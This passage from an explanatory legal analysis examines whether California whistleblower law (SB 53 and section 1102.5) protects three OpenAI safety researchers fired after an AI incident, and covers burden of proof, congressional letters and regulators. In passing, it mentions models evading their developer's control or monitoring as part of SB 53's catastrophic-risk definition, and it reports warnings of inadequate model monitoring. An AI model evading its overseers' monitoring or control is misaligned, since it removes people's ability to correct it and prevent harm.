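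| What the information must concern | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's own rules for AI developers |

Under both statutes the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a problem, so a reasonable mistake does not remove the protection. Neither statute covers contractors. Lawmakers removed them from SB 53 before passing it, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI says these protections apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law, which is likely but not confirmed for Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

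SB 53 is unclear about who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide. Korbak and Balesni would have a strong claim to be covered because they investigated a serious incident. Wang would probably qualify through her work on safety cases, though OpenAI could argue that a program manager was not "responsible" for the risk in the sense the law requires.

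A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face incident involved one of the listed kinds of behaviour, but the known damage was far below the threshold. An employee could still argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse, because the definition does not require the harm to have happened.

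Reporting a violation of SB 53 itself would often be easier. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about such risks and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Members of Congress wrote to Altman in August that OpenAI had released a model in February without certain safeguards its Preparedness Framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An employee who had told a manager that this broke the framework might well have had protection without having to predict fifty deaths.

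### The burden of proof

In a lawsuit under SB 53, the employee must first show that her protected activity was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. If she does, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. LawAI notes that California law shifts the burden in the same way for other employees who report violations of SB 53.

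Suppose a safety researcher tells her manager that the company has failed to report an incident to the state. Three weeks later, the company fires her for sending a confidential file to the wrong person. She then finds a message in which the manager complains about her report and suggests looking through her email. That message might be enough to show that her report was a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then need convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the file alone, perhaps records showing that it had fired others for the same mistake.

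OpenAI can refer publicly to a breach of trust without describing it, but if the burden of proof shifted to the company, such a vague reference would do very little to meet it. To shift the burden, the three would first have to identify a protected disclosure, and none of them has publicly described one as the cause of the firing.

SB 53 also lets an employee ask for a temporary court order before the case is over. The judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, which is close to the harm the three describe in their letter. But the temporary order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. Under section 1102.5, an employer owes a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which LawAI calls "meagre". Damages from a lawsuit could cost a company more.

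### How the rules fit the conduct in dispute

Korbak's contact with METR falls outside both statutes because METR is a private nonprofit. That is true even if, as he says, talking to METR was his job. Section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which protects, for example, a compliance officer who routinely reports violations to her boss. The phrase does not add METR to the list of people an employee can tell.

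His better defence is that OpenAI had given him permission. If it had, he broke no rule and didn't need a whistleblower law to excuse what he did. But an at-will employer can fire someone because of a mistaken belief, so proving that he had permission might show that the dismissal was unfair but not that it was unlawful.

A more specific allegation appeared in late October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and the setting deletes messages after a chosen time.

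OpenAI's public statements of 1 and 9 October had not mentioned phones or Signal. If the report is right, these chats may be the undisclosed breach, and Wang's case is more like the other two than her account suggests. But the setting alone does not show what anyone wrote, and many people use it for ordinary conversation. Constantin reports that the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Korbak's role in an investigation for which OpenAI gave METR confidential material, so they presumably mean they shared nothing without approval.

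Greenblatt worked for a private organisation, so whistleblower law would not protect the chats either. They could still be important evidence. A court could question the participants but might be unable to recover the deleted messages, and each side could then blame the other for their loss.

Balesni's edited materials raise the same problem as Korbak's messages, since neither list includes rival companies or private safety organisations. Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. If Balesni removed every secret, as the letter suggests, OpenAI could not rely on that exception, but he would still not have disclosed the materials to a recipient on either list. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a covered employee could probably take the same facts to the attorney general with much better protection.

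Wang's case, as she tells it, hardly involves a disclosure. She says she opened an executive's email by accident and then told the executive, who may have had authority over her. But she was reporting her own mistake and a fault in the email system, not wrongdoing. Her case would be different if she had found evidence of a crime in the message and raised it with someone responsible, but she has not publicly claimed that.

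Concerns raised inside the company have the best protection, provided they are about a subject the statutes cover. A researcher who reports that a particular model can evade its monitoring and could carry out a hugely damaging cyberattack has a much stronger claim than one who tells a manager that OpenAI is moving too fast, which is an opinion that neither statute clearly covers. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times account that House Democrats cite. Constantin does not identify the employees, and nothing public links their warning to the three dismissals.

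Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee because the employer believes they "may disclose" a violation to the authorities, even if they have told the authorities nothing. The California attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI and the first reports of a federal inquiry came in the same week as the firings. If OpenAI fired any of the three because it feared they would talk to those investigators, METR's legal status would be irrelevant. But there is no public evidence that any of them had approached an investigator or that OpenAI thought they might.

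### Unprotected and unjustified

Bullock reached much the same conclusion about the law before the three published their account. Nolan quotes him as writing that California whistleblowers are protected only when they go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. Bullock wrote that giving information to an outside safety organisation "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that in his opinion it probably shouldn't be.

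The two statutes support the first part of his view, at least for California. The second part is a policy judgement, and he gives no reason for it in the quoted post. One plausible reason is that companies could hardly keep secrets if any employee could share them with any private group calling itself a safety organisation. Such a group might have weak security or close ties to a competitor, and the public would have no say in how it used the information.

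LawAI's analysis also gives some support to the opposite case. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The law can therefore fully protect an employee who warns officials, even if none of them is equipped to use the warning. METR, by contrast, has people who can read agents' transcripts and recognise a problem. As a middle course, a legislature could protect what employees tell an evaluator that the company has brought in. That rule would suit Korbak's situation fairly well but would do less for Balesni, whose project depended on talking to competitors.

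In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026), who helps AI employees speak out, presented the firings as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous. Before the firings, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) had urged Congress to strengthen proposals for a federal law in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the current and former employees who signed the 2024 letter on a right to warn, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also cited the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister as an example of how hard retaliation is to prove.

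Koch and his co-authors want better law, which is consistent with Bullock's description of current law. No lawyer is known to have publicly argued that existing law protected the three researchers' contact with outside groups.

Bullock also wrote that the lack of protection did not necessarily make it "right or acceptable" to fire them. If Korbak gave METR exactly what OpenAI had asked him to give, firing him for it would be indefensible even if it was legal. Conversely, an employee who makes a protected report may also have done something that deserves dismissal. In the public argument over whether the three were "whistleblowers", people often confuse legal protection with whether the firings were justified. The three mostly describe authorised work, not an attempt to expose OpenAI.

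### Questions from Congress

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send the company a "demand for transparency". Campaigners also criticized OpenAI. One contrasted Altman's public support for slowing AI development with the firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026).

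Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, made the demand in a letter to Altman dated 29 October. According to Constantin, it contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. It is the only official request known to deal directly with the firings. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

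Full answers to the lawmakers' questions would settle several of the main disputes. But the lawmakers assumed part of what is in dispute when they described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description does not match the reason Wang says OpenAI gave her.

A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A House committee would normally compel documents or testimony by subpoena, and the majority party controls the committees. In August, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring about the sworn testimony that House Democrats wanted from AI chief executives.

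An earlier exchange shows how much a company can leave out when it answers lawmakers. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked it to publish the logs. One question was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, without releasing the logs. Casar's office called the response "insufficient". In their October letter, the lawmakers complained that the reply also didn't mention the two employees' warnings.

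OpenAI may have replied privately to the October letter, but no reply had become public by 5 December 2026, three weeks after the deadline.

### State and federal investigators

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power than Casar to compel disclosure. He can issue an investigative subpoena for a company's records, and a court can enforce it. But his inquiry concerns cybersecurity, which does not suggest that he is investigating the dismissals.

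If Bonta demanded OpenAI's communications about the Hugging Face incident in the inquiry, the company might still have to produce Korbak's messages to METR and the agreement that governed them. That demand would be much less likely to cover records of Wang's access to an executive's mailbox. Investigators tend to keep what they obtain confidential unless they bring a case, so the attorney general could learn what happened long before the public does.

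The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened its own investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation does not specifically cover the firings. The FTC might take an interest if OpenAI had misled consumers about its safety work, but an unfair dismissal would not by itself be covered.

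SB 53 gives the attorney general sole power to seek fines of up to $1 million when a large developer misses a required report, makes a false statement the law forbids or fails to follow its own framework. Retaliation does not carry those fines, but an employee can sue for it, and California's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations of section 1102.5. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly report on the warnings received from covered employees. Because the report will be anonymous, it might show that safety staff were using the official channel but would not reveal whether any of the three had done so.

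### The oversight bodies and the courts

The bodies the three wrote to could probably learn more than Congress, and sooner. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it could presumably ask management for the investigation file without a subpoena. It could then confirm, without publishing any secrets, whether investigators had confronted the people they accused with the undisclosed breach.

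As of 5 December 2026, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council were not known to have replied publicly to the letter.

The three could seek records themselves by suing. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, although a judge may keep trade secrets out of public view. If their contracts required private arbitration, much of the process might stay confidential. The three would also have to give evidence about their own conduct, including any Signal chats.

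As of 5 December 2026, no lawsuit, formal complaint or settlement had been publicly reported, though a complaint to the Labor Commissioner or a settlement could exist without the press knowing. California generally allows a year to file a retaliation complaint with the commissioner, so the three would have until about the end of September 2027.
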